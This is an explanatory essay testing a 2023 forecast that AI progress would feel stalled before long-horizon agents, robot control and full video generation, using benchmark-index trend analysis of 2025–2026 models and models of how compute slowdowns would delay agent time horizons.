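# Would AI progress stall before long-horizon agents, robot control and full video generation arrive?

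## The 2023 forecast and what it claimed

A lull in AI progress is a period of at least several months in which AI systems improve clearly more slowly than their earlier trend, before the pace recovers. Forecasters have long argued about whether to expect one. On 6 October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old, an engineer named Hunter Jay published *My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026* on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the public debate about AI forecasting. Jay guessed year by year how language models, agents, robots and video would develop, and said where a lull would fall if one came.

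Jay ran Ripe Robotics, an Australian company whose robots pick apples and stone fruit, from 2019 to 2024. The dates come from HunterJay's forum profile, and the full name comes from the farm-technology site growAG. Jay was about to change projects and wanted to know what might be practical in a few years. The guesses were mostly intuitive, based on a few days' thought and no serious research, and Jay gave each one about a 40% to 70% chance of being right. One reader complained in the comments that the list gave nobody a reason to change their mind, and Jay agreed that it was speculation. But the guesses have dates, and most are specific enough to be proved wrong.

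In the forecast's section on 2025, Jay guessed that "if there ever feels like a lull in progress," it would be in the period leading up to models good enough for robot control, agents that work over long time frames, and "full form video generation". Jay did not expect any of these on a large scale in 2025.

Strictly, the guess is only about when a lull would come, if one came. If progress had continued, the guess would have gone untested, and only a lull at some other time could have refuted it. The period it covers also has no fixed end, since it lasts until the three capabilities arrive. And the verb is "feels", so a change of mood among observers might be enough to make it true. Jay's later review marked the guess "Leans True", a grade that such loose wording makes easier to get.

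For 2024, Jay expected GPT-5 or an equivalent, as big a step up from GPT-4 as GPT-4 had been from GPT-3.5. Agents built on it would fill in forms and work in spreadsheets, but would fail on tasks that had too many branches or took longer than about half an hour. In 2025 they would manage longer tasks, and robots run by language models would appear, mostly in demonstrations. In 2026 progress would seem to accelerate again, as agents and robots came into common use and models kept learning inside virtual environments. Jay did not explain the lull in between, but the order of events suggests that by 2025 chatbots would be good enough that further gains were hard to notice, while the products likely to impress people next would still be unreliable.

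### From chatbots to agents, robots and video

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple connected units, with a number (a "weight") setting the strength of each connection. Most current models use a design called the transformer. Its "attention" mechanism helps the model focus on the parts of the input that matter most, such as the words a sentence's meaning depends on (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

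The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run large amounts of existing text through the network, which predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave the true next token. The penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and large when *p* is tiny. An algorithm then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens.

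A pretrained model is good at continuing text but much less good at doing what a user wants. Reinforcement learning helps close that gap. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from human ratings, which is how developers turned language models into polite chatbots, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Unlike pretraining, which can only imitate what people have already produced, reinforcement learning can find methods that nobody wrote down, provided there is a way to score the result.

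Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per weight per token, so a model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Until recently, improvement came largely from increasing training compute. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, more of the improvement has come from techniques applied after pretraining and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Jay's scheme, in which GPT-5 and GPT-6 are equal steps, fits the earlier pattern.

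A developer can apply the same recipe to video or robot movements by cutting them into sequences and training a network to predict them. Jay expected that by 2026 a single model would handle text, images, audio and video, and also send commands to software agents and robots. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop. It outputs an action, such as a mouse click or a line of code, and receives the result as its next input. A robot runs the same loop through cameras and motors. A video model doesn't interact with the outside world this way, but it has to keep a face or a room consistent over thousands of frames. Chatbots in 2023 had plenty of knowledge but could do little with it, so agents, robots and video models seemed the natural next products.

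Long-horizon tasks are harder than chat because mistakes persist. Someone who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can ask again, but an agent that misreads a file at the third step may build the next forty on the misreading. Systems that act may also be slower to improve. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation between the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Cotra restates Narayanan's argument that a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to meet real conditions in order to fail in ways it can learn from. Collecting those failures takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects. If that is right, we should expect a gap between good chatbots and good agents even if progress in the underlying models doesn't slow.

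### What would count as arrival

Jay's guesses for 2026 are more modest than the capabilities named in the sentence about the lull, and the two are easy to confuse. Jay did not define the full capabilities, so the figures in the right-hand column below are one reasonable reading.

| Capability | Jay's guess for 2026 | Threshold for the full capability |
|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon agents | Digital agents in common use, well past the half-hour limit of 2024 | Work that would take a person a full working day, at an 80% success rate as well as at 50% |
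| General robot control | General-purpose robots useful for some tasks, such as cleaning and sorting; expensive, rare and not very reliable, but in production at scale | One model that does ordinary household or warehouse jobs on instruction, in places absent from its training, with nobody standing by |
| Full video generation | Realistic automatic video, better than the images of DALL-E 3 (OpenAI's image generator of 2023), but under 60 seconds before it looks strange | A coherent video of film length, about 90 minutes, from a single request and with no human editing |

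The success rate in the first row matters a great deal, because a looser standard, such as success half the time, gives much longer tasks for the same model. Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By the standard of reliable completion, Jay's half-hour limit for 2024 was generous.

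Unlike the other two guesses, Jay's guess for video is an upper limit, so a model that produced five good minutes of video unaided in 2026 would prove it wrong. Jay had already raised the video guesses after a friend who read the draft said they were too low. Because of this limit, Jay's timetable has progress picking up again in 2026 while full video generation is still missing, so the predicted recovery did not depend on all three capabilities arriving first.

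No one should have expected all three guesses to come true. If each had a 40% to 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all three coming true would be between 6% and 34%. They are not independent, because all three depend on the same underlying models, so the true figure is probably higher, but it cannot exceed the chance of the least likely guess.

### Lulls, perceived lulls and plateaus

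A lull is a period when progress falls below its trend and then recovers. A perceived lull is a period that observers experience as slow, whether or not measurements show any slowing, and this is the kind that Jay's word "feels" describes. One can easily occur without the other. According to one account that circulated among forecasters, GPT-3's average performance rose smoothly during training, while its skill at any particular task, such as addition, tended to jump from almost nothing to almost perfect. Someone who judged progress by three tasks on which its skill had not yet jumped would have seen a standstill.

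A plateau is a lasting end to most of the improvement from a given method. People usually picture it as a sigmoid, or S-curve, which begins like an exponential and then flattens. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* grants that the slogan "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" is technically true, and gives the total number of cases in an epidemic as the classic example. Its technological example is the airspeed record, which it interprets as three or four successive generations of progress. The definition of a plateau has to mention a method because, as in that case, a new method can take over when an old one flattens. The old method has then reached a plateau, but the field has had at most a lull. During a slowdown, nobody can be sure whether it is a plateau or a lull.

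Slowing down is not the same as stopping, either. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-curve to the time horizons of AI agents, that is, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. The data come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on tasks of known length. The curve is

*h* = γ · σ(δ₁*d* + δ₂), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

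Here *h* is the time horizon, *d* is the model's release date, γ is the ceiling that the curve approaches, and δ₁ and δ₂ set its steepness and position. Far below the ceiling, *h* grows exponentially at a proportional rate of δ₁. At the midpoint, where *h* = γ/2, that rate has dropped to δ₁/2, so progress measured in doublings has slowed markedly, even though *h* gains more hours per month there than at any other point. The paper places recent models on the nearly straight stretch around the midpoint and says that a later plateau is "not clear". It fits the curve to a small set of past models to locate the bend and does not offer the result as an accurate forecast, so the fit is weak evidence about where any ceiling lies.

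### How surprising would a lull be?

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a 2008 debate in which the economist Robin Hanson argued against Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, that an AI revolution would be gradual, like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. In late 2021 Yudkowsky had a similar argument with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expected something close to a smooth curve rather than the jumps Yudkowsky expected.

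One reader objected that both men were neglecting a third possibility, in which progress hits a major obstacle and stalls for a while. The reader pointed out that AI had not yet mastered games such as StarCraft II and Dota 2 without human demonstrations or hand-made rewards. The standard answer was that for fifteen years people had been listing things AI could not do, and that AI had since become able to do nearly everything on the old lists.

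Another participant, who tried to work out what each man's view implied, thought a lull would surprise Yudkowsky much less than it would Christiano. If general intelligence still requires new insights, and these come irregularly, lulls are normal. Yudkowsky had said that AI seemed to be moving faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020. He called this a rough intuitive feeling, and the period he perceived as slower included the release of GPT-2 and GPT-3. But a long plateau at a high level would prove him wrong, because he expected AI to transform the world before it had any large effect on the economy, and a plateau would give companies time to put AI to use.

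A participant who expected smooth progress pointed out that lulls are easier to produce than spurts, because slower growth in investment is enough to cause a lull. If developers double their spending on compute every year, a board can remove that source of progress by holding spending flat for a year. A spurt of the same size would require quadrupling spending that year, which gets harder the more they already spend. This argument does not depend on who is right about insights. A lull could therefore begin for financial reasons unrelated to agents, robots or video and still fall inside Jay's window.

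### Jay's reasons for a longer delay

Jay did consider what might cause a longer delay, but for the bigger question of when superintelligence would arrive. The post gives a 50% chance of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) by 2029, with superintelligence very soon afterwards. If superintelligence had not appeared by the end of the decade, Jay would expect one of three explanations to be true.

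Regulation might have slowed development significantly, which Jay said in the comments would be welcome. Or researchers might have found no new idea on the scale of the transformer, which would matter only if existing methods were going to reach a limit.

The third explanation bears most directly on the three capabilities. The step from an "oracle", a system that answers questions, to a system that acts might be unexpectedly hard. Models would then keep gaining knowledge they could not act on, which Jay called an "oracle overhang". Once somebody found a design that worked as an agent, it would suddenly be as capable as a million people with everything the oracles knew. Until then, progress on agents and robots would appear to stall, even while scores on question-and-answer tests kept rising.

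Jay did not list money or data, although a commenter soon brought up the supply of text. Bengio and colleagues give data and energy as examples of what could slow or flatten progress before 2030.

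## How a lull is measured, and what happened in 2025

A single benchmark (a standard test for AI models) is a poor way to detect a lull, because it covers only a narrow range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of tests that are too easy or too hard to tell two models apart. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reading, although o3 is the better model. GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best models reach the top and the scores stop moving. Scores on a single benchmark would therefore stay flat, rise quickly and then flatten again, even if the models were improving at a constant rate.

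Ho and colleagues borrowed a method that exam boards use to compare students who took different exams. Most of the team works at the research group Epoch AI, which publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale.

### One scale from many tests

The method gives each model *m* a capability *C*ₘ, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*_b and a slope α_b. The expected score is

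score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b(*C*ₘ − *D*_b)),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the time-horizon formula above. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35.

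Saturation follows from the formula. On ARC-AGI, a model should score about 25% at 140, 72% at 150, 96% at 160 and 99.8% at 174. The 14 points from 160 to 174 are about a year's progress at the recent rate, but they raise the ARC-AGI score by only about four percentage points.

A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. This works because many models take several of the same benchmarks. If nearly all the models that took two tests did worse on the second, the second is harder, and a model that took only that test is rated higher for the same score. Ho and colleagues published a version that used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It did not use release dates or training compute, so the steady rise they found over time was not built into the method.

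Only differences between scores are meaningful, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch therefore sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index has no maximum score, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, so a lull can't come from models reaching the top of the scale. However, scores become less certain when few benchmarks are hard enough to separate the best models.

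A single number is a crude but useful summary of what a model can do. Ho and colleagues found that the index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data. But gains in one field can mask a slowdown in another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives that OpenAI model 166 overall and 170 for mathematics, but only 164 for software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. The index also covers only language models. Robot control and video generation could both stall without affecting it, so for two of the three capabilities in Jay's forecast it measures, at best, progress in the underlying technology.

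### Testing for a change in trend

Scores that vary around a straight line will always contain stretches that look slow or fast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tests whether one such stretch was a real change in the trend. From 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, Epoch kept the 17 that set a new record. It fitted one straight line to their scores, then two lines joined at a bend. To place the bend, it tried 5,000 possible dates and kept the one that left the smallest squared errors.

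Two joined lines always fit at least as well as one, so the Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds a penalty for each adjustable number. A lower score is better. The single line scored 48.8 and the bent line 43.6. The standard conversion, *e* raised to half the difference, gives odds of about 13 to 1 for the bend. A stricter criterion, the BIC, gave about 6 to 1. When Epoch redrew the data at random 2,000 times, the bent line scored better on AIC in 90% of the redrawn sets and on BIC in about 80%.

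Epoch's best estimate for the date of the bend was 8 April 2024, when progress sped up from about 8 points a year to about 15. The 90% confidence interval for that date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, a span of 17 months, even though the rate nearly doubled and Epoch had twenty months of later data. A milder change would be harder to find.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the same finding more rigorously. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of the data, checked how well each predicted the following months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. On three of four measures, the best predictor was a pair of separate straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. Reasoning models are language models trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the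 first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Reasoning models started higher than ordinary models and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the evidence that progress sped up is much stronger than the evidence for any particular curve.

These tests are retrospective. The best evidence on detecting a change as it happens comes from simulations by Ho and colleagues, who generated artificial scores in which progress suddenly doubled. Their method usually detected the change within two to three months. It also reported a change in 38% of the runs in which nothing had changed, which is a high error rate for a method that might be used to make decisions.

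A slowdown is harder to detect than a speed-up. If progress normally runs at *r* points a year, doubling that rate puts it *r* points above the old trend after a year, while halving it puts it only *r*/2 points below. Slower progress also means fewer record-breaking models, so there are fewer data points to judge from.

### How long a lull could go unnoticed

Epoch AI estimates, using data dated 1 September 2026, that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If this rate suddenly halved, the best score would fall behind the earlier trend by 7 points a year, or 3.5 points after six months.

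That is about the size of the uncertainty in a single score. In the same data, Claude Fable 5, the record holder of June 2026, has a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, roughly 3 points either way. Epoch also calculates a range for where the next record-setting model should score if the trend holds. For June 2026, the bottom of that range was 3 points below the trend line. If progress slowed to half speed, the best models would take about five months to fall that far below the line.

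Even then, nobody can see a slowdown until someone releases a model. The thirteen reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026 arrived 53 days apart on average, with gaps ranging from 16 to 104 days. One model below the band would not be enough to show a slowdown, because about one in twenty should land there by chance, and waiting for a second adds about two months. Half-speed progress could therefore easily last seven to nine months before the index gave good evidence of it, and a six-month lull could begin and end without anyone being able to show that it had happened. A complete stop would show up sooner, but for its first three months it would look like an ordinary gap between releases.

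Epoch also revises old scores as new results come in. GPT-6 Astra first scored 166 but stood at 169 by November 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records a switch to a new statistical method on 4 November, which may explain the difference. Those three points are nearly as large as the shortfall in the example, so only scores from the same version of the index can be safely compared.

### Why 2025 felt slow

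Talk of a slowdown began before 2025. In November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. The model was expensive and relied mainly on more pretraining. It scored 137.6 on the index, below the 142.7 of o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier. GPT-4.5 was about 2 points above the trend for models of its kind, but that trend rose by only 6 points a year, and the faster trend for reasoning models had already overtaken it.

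In an essay from early 2025, a writer at Epoch AI described "a general sense among observers" that progress since GPT-4 had been slower than expected. The writer blamed slow growth in training compute and predicted that the year's new models would bring a jump at least as big as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The writer's median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 90% by the end of 2025. The actual figure, according to Jay's later review, was about 81%. This was a large gain from about 49% for o1, but it fell short of the forecast.

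GPT-5 followed on 7 August 2025, and many users found it underwhelming. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the launch, but some users wanted it back, and OpenAI restored it to paying customers within days. People had expected a step like the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which was about 7 points on the index. The step from the original GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 24 points. A point may not represent exactly the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, but the difference is too large for that to change which step was bigger.

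The number of steps in between had changed. Nine other models held the record between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so almost nobody experienced the 24-point gain all at once. Someone who had been using o3 since April gained about 3 points. GPT-5, with the same abilities, would surely have caused a sensation if OpenAI had released nothing between March 2023 and August 2025.

### What the measurements showed

The table compares the best score on the index during this period with the trend line that Epoch fitted to record-setting reasoning models. The values are rounded from the September 2026 data, and the trend values are read off the line for each date shown.

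| Date | Record holder | Best score | Trend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 141.0 | +1.7 |
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 145.1 | −0.5 |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 145.7 | +1.4 |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 147.8 | −0.3 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.1 | −0.1 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 152.4 | −2.1 |
| 13 November 2025 | still GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 153.9 | −3.6 |
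| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 154.1 | −1.0 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 155.0 | +0.1 |

GPT-5, which had supposedly confirmed the slowdown, was almost exactly on the trend line the day it came out. The best score rose by 12.4 points in 2025, slightly less than the longer trend of 14 points a year but about 1.5 times the rate before April 2024. So 2025, when people talked about a lull, was part of the fastest period in the index's history up to then.

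The record stood still from mid-December 2024 to the end of March, but it started that stretch above the trend line. The largest shortfall came later. Between 7 August and 17 November the record rose by only 0.3 points, and by mid-November it was 3.6 points below the line, the same shortfall as in the half-speed example. Anyone who had this chart then would have had reason to worry, but Google and OpenAI released two stronger models within a month and closed the gap. Progress may have paused for about three months, or it may have continued steadily inside the companies, which happened to release their results together. The index contains only released models, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Three months is too short, and the evidence too thin, to call this a lull. Epoch also drew the trend line in hindsight, fitting it to models that did not yet exist in November 2025.

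The spring and summer figures are less certain than the table suggests. GPT-5 has no error range because Epoch defines its score as 150, but o3 has a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. The gain from o3 to GPT-5 was therefore probably between 1.5 and 4.7 points, over a period in which the trend rose by 4.4. Progress could have kept pace with the trend or slowed to about a third of that rate. The index does rule out a long or deep lull, because the best models were back on the trend line by December.

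People who felt that AI progress had slowed in 2025 may have been partly right about ordinary uses, which the index covers poorly. Epoch's April 2026 report pointed out that the three measures that sped up are mostly about programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes it easy to train models for them, and the companies had done so deliberately. The fourth measure, built from WeirdML, showed no speed-up. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not been training for. However, Epoch had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models and could easily have missed a change. Someone who mainly used ChatGPT to draft letters might have been right that it had hardly improved.

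### Jay's own grade

Jay returned to *My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026* after 27 months and graded each prediction in a comment. Jay rated the lull prediction "Leans True" because there had been "talk of feeling like there was a lull in early-mid 2025", up to and including the launch of GPT-5, and because robot control, agents that could work for more than a few hours, and full video generation had not yet taken off.

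The second reason shows only that the open-ended period had not ended, so the grade depends on the talk of a lull. That talk is fair evidence that people perceived one, and in that sense the prediction came true, but the complaints of late 2024 would have been equally good evidence.

If the claim is about a measured lull, it is false for the months Jay named. The best score was within half a point of the trend in late March, June and August, and above it in April. The weak stretch from August to November doesn't support the grade, because most of it came after the talk Jay was describing. Jay's other grades also count against a lull. In the same review, Jay counted it as true that language models had kept improving and that agents could work for longer, and reported a rise from about 74% to about 100% on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. In a review a year earlier, Jay had already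 judged the best models to be as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 had been of GPT-3.5.

Jay called the lull prediction probably the least likely of the 2025 guesses to come out mostly right. It was partly right about the mood, two years ahead, when few people were forecasting how AI progress would feel. But anyone who had used it to predict what models could do in August 2025 would have guessed too low.

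### The index up to November 2026

The record kept rising through the first half of 2026, to 156.2 in February, 158.6 in March and 161.7 in April. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 on 9 June. No model in Epoch's data had beaten it by mid-August, when the record was 2 points below the trend. This lull resembled the previous autumn's and ended the same way, with GPT-6 Astra bringing the record back to the trend in September.

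Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Two days later, Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported its score as 174, 5 points above GPT-6 Astra's previous high of 169. Globaia, a site that plots Epoch's scores, has the same figure for the record. The trend line from September, extended to mid-November, gives 168, with a band from about 164 to 174. That line comes from the older version of the index, and Astra's revision suggests that the newer version may score top models about 3 points higher. Subtracting those 3 points would leave Fable 5.2 at 171, still 3 points above the line, so the index showed no lull in progress in November 2026.

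A model can set a record on the index without being competent at a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models, including the two that top the index, tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

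## Computing power, money and political consent

The models that set records in November 2026 ran on chips that developers had ordered long before, in data centers that usually take a year or more to build. A cut in chip orders would therefore take time to show up in benchmark results. It could also slow progress on agents, robots and video at the same time, because developers train all three kinds of model on similar chips and rely on many of the same investors for funding.

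### From money to models

A developer's compute is the total computing power of the chips it owns or rents. Some of it runs finished models for customers, which is called inference, and some trains the next model. Much of the rest goes to experiments, in which researchers test new methods on small models before risking a full training run. If compute grows more slowly, the developer has to expand at least one of these uses more slowly. Smaller training runs and fewer experiments directly weaken the next model, and turning away customers weakens it indirectly because it leaves less money for chips.

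Adding compute also takes longer as the sums get larger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from 2025, gives these estimates:

| What the developer needs | Investment | Time from plan to use |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
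| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase in compute at once, because nobody knows what it would earn. Epoch AI expects them to pay for about a tenfold increase and see how the products sell before deciding on the next. Each tenfold step adds roughly a year to the wait. In 2025 OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would have had a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Allowing for the longer waits, Epoch moved that date to about 2035.

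A developer could hide such a slowdown for a while by moving chips from experiments to training. Epoch thought this could keep training runs growing fivefold a year for another year or two. But with fewer experiments, some better methods would go undiscovered, which would slow progress later.

There was little sign of this slowdown in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, triple the 2025 figure. The forecast had growth of 2.2-fold. Lead times can also shrink. Elon Musk's company xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was typical. The argument about lead times is sound, but it has so far predicted the slowdown too early.

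### A model of a compute slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how much a slowdown in compute would delay long-horizon agents. They measured progress by METR's time horizons. Their model has two equations:

*Y* = *F*(*AC*)

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) · *E*^λ

*Y* is the time horizon at 50% success, *C* is training compute and *E* is the compute used for experiments. *A* is the quality of the algorithms, which doubles when better methods get twice as much from each arithmetic operation. In the first equation, the time horizon depends on "effective" compute, *A* times *C*. In the second, more experiments speed up improvement in the algorithms (λ), but each improvement makes the next one harder to find (β).

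Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that algorithms improve at a proportional rate of *E*^λ / *A*^β, up to a constant. That rate can hold steady only if the numerator and denominator grow equally fast, so it settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. If experimental compute stopped growing, *A*^β would keep rising and algorithmic progress would fade. The model's central assumption is that finding better algorithms takes compute, so they can't take over as a separate source of progress when compute runs short.

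Let ε be the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute, with algorithms held fixed. If training and experiments keep their shares of the total, then

growth of *Y* = ε · (1 + λ/β) · growth of total research compute.

From 2019 to 2025 both time horizons and compute grew at roughly constant rates, so Whitfill and colleagues treat the multiplier as a constant and read it off the past:

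future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth.

One check uses values of about 0.454 for ε and 0.95 for λ/β, which make the multiplier about 0.89. A tenfold increase in research compute would then lengthen the time horizon about 7.7-fold in the long run. The larger training run accounts for a factor of 2.8 and better algorithms for 2.7, so nearly half the effect (on a logarithmic scale) depends on the assumption about experiments.

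To go from 40-hour tasks (a working week) to 2,000-hour tasks (a working year), the time horizon has to grow 50-fold, or double 5.6 times. If it doubles every 3.6 months, that takes about 20 months. Under the formula, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so each doubling takes 7.2 months and the same increase takes about 41 months. These growth rates are on a logarithmic scale, so halving a rate of fourfold a year gives twofold a year. The table starts from fourfold growth a year, which is roughly what OpenAI achieved in 2024 and 2025.

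| Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time of the time horizon | Time from 40 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.6 months | 20 months |
| 3-fold | 4.5 months | 26 months |
| 2.5-fold | 5.4 months | 31 months |
| 2-fold | 7.2 months | 41 months |
| 1.5-fold | 12.3 months | 69 months |

Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's past compute from its tax filings and other data, then added the company's spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. On those projections, compute keeps growing at about its old rate until around 2028 and then slows. Agents that complete one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At an 80% success rate, one-month tasks would come seven years later than on that trend. One-week tasks at 50% would be delayed by only about two years.

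The delays are longer for harder milestones because agents reach the easier ones before the slowdown has had much effect. Tasks that take a single working day are a much easier target than tasks that take a month, so the model would predict a shorter delay for them. The outlook for long-horizon agents is therefore less gloomy than the forecast's headline numbers suggest.

### How far to trust it

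Any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years will appear proportional, whether or not one causes the other, so the historical trends do little to support the formula. A test on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, provides better evidence because the models in each family share a training method but differ in compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute in a nearly straight line. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within the families, and for 95% after the researchers corrected for how efficiently each model had used its compute. However, most of these time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute. Whitfill and colleagues do not regard the test as decisive. When they included the flattening in the forecast, the delay to one-week tasks grew from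 two years to seven.

The forecast also depends on one company. More data was available on OpenAI's compute and time horizons than on any other company's, but even the estimates of its past compute relied on guesses about which chips it used and what it paid for them. Its 2025 projections are now old, and it is no longer the obvious stand-in for the field. By November 2026, Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year against OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and Anthropic's model held the record on Epoch's capabilities index. If OpenAI had to slow down in 2028, a richer competitor could carry on, so the whole field would slow only if something limited several developers at once.

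Adding human researchers to the model changes little. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year while compute growth halves, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do the research themselves could matter much more, but the model excludes them by assumption.

The 3.6-month doubling time in the example is also a problem for the formula, because it is nearly twice as fast as the seven-month doubling of 2019–2025. Compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate in that period, so by the formula, compute would have had to grow about tenfold a year to produce the faster doubling. OpenAI's grew about fourfold. If time horizons really have been doubling every 3.6 months, something other than the amount of compute must have sped them up, and the multiplier isn't constant. The formula is still useful for estimating the effect of a slowdown if everything else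 stays the same, but other factors have changed recently.

### How much room is left

The worldwide supply of AI chips was still growing fast in late 2026. Epoch AI reported in October that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. The rate was about sixfold in 2023, when companies were rushing to buy Nvidia's H100 after ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the signs of this are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom doubled the total computing power of its shipments of TPUs, the chips that Google designs.

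The leading developers have increased their computing power faster than the supply of chips has grown by taking a larger share of it. At the end of 2025 OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two companies that together have 20% of the world's compute quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. They would have 40% in about two and a half years and about 80% in five, after which they could grow only as fast as the industry.

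For agents, the table above gives a rough estimate of the effect. If the leading companies' compute growth fell from fourfold to threefold or 2.5-fold a year, 20 months of progress would take 26 to 31 months. The slowdown would be gradual and probably too mild to detect in its first year. It would also have no obvious end, so it might not count as a lull.

Keeping up fourfold growth at that point would mean more than doubling the industry's spending every year. Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and concluded that the growth of compute is "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon". Epoch still did not expect progress to stop suddenly, and one reason to agree is that compute keeps growing even when spending is flat. Suppose the computing power of the world's AI chips tripled in one year, spending then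 stayed at that year's level, and chips kept giving about 30% more computing power per dollar each year. If no chips were retired, the total would still grow by 87% in the first year of flat spending and 60% in the second.

Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than raw computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. That capacity is useful for training agents as well as selling them, since agents learn by attempting tasks, and each attempt uses inference.

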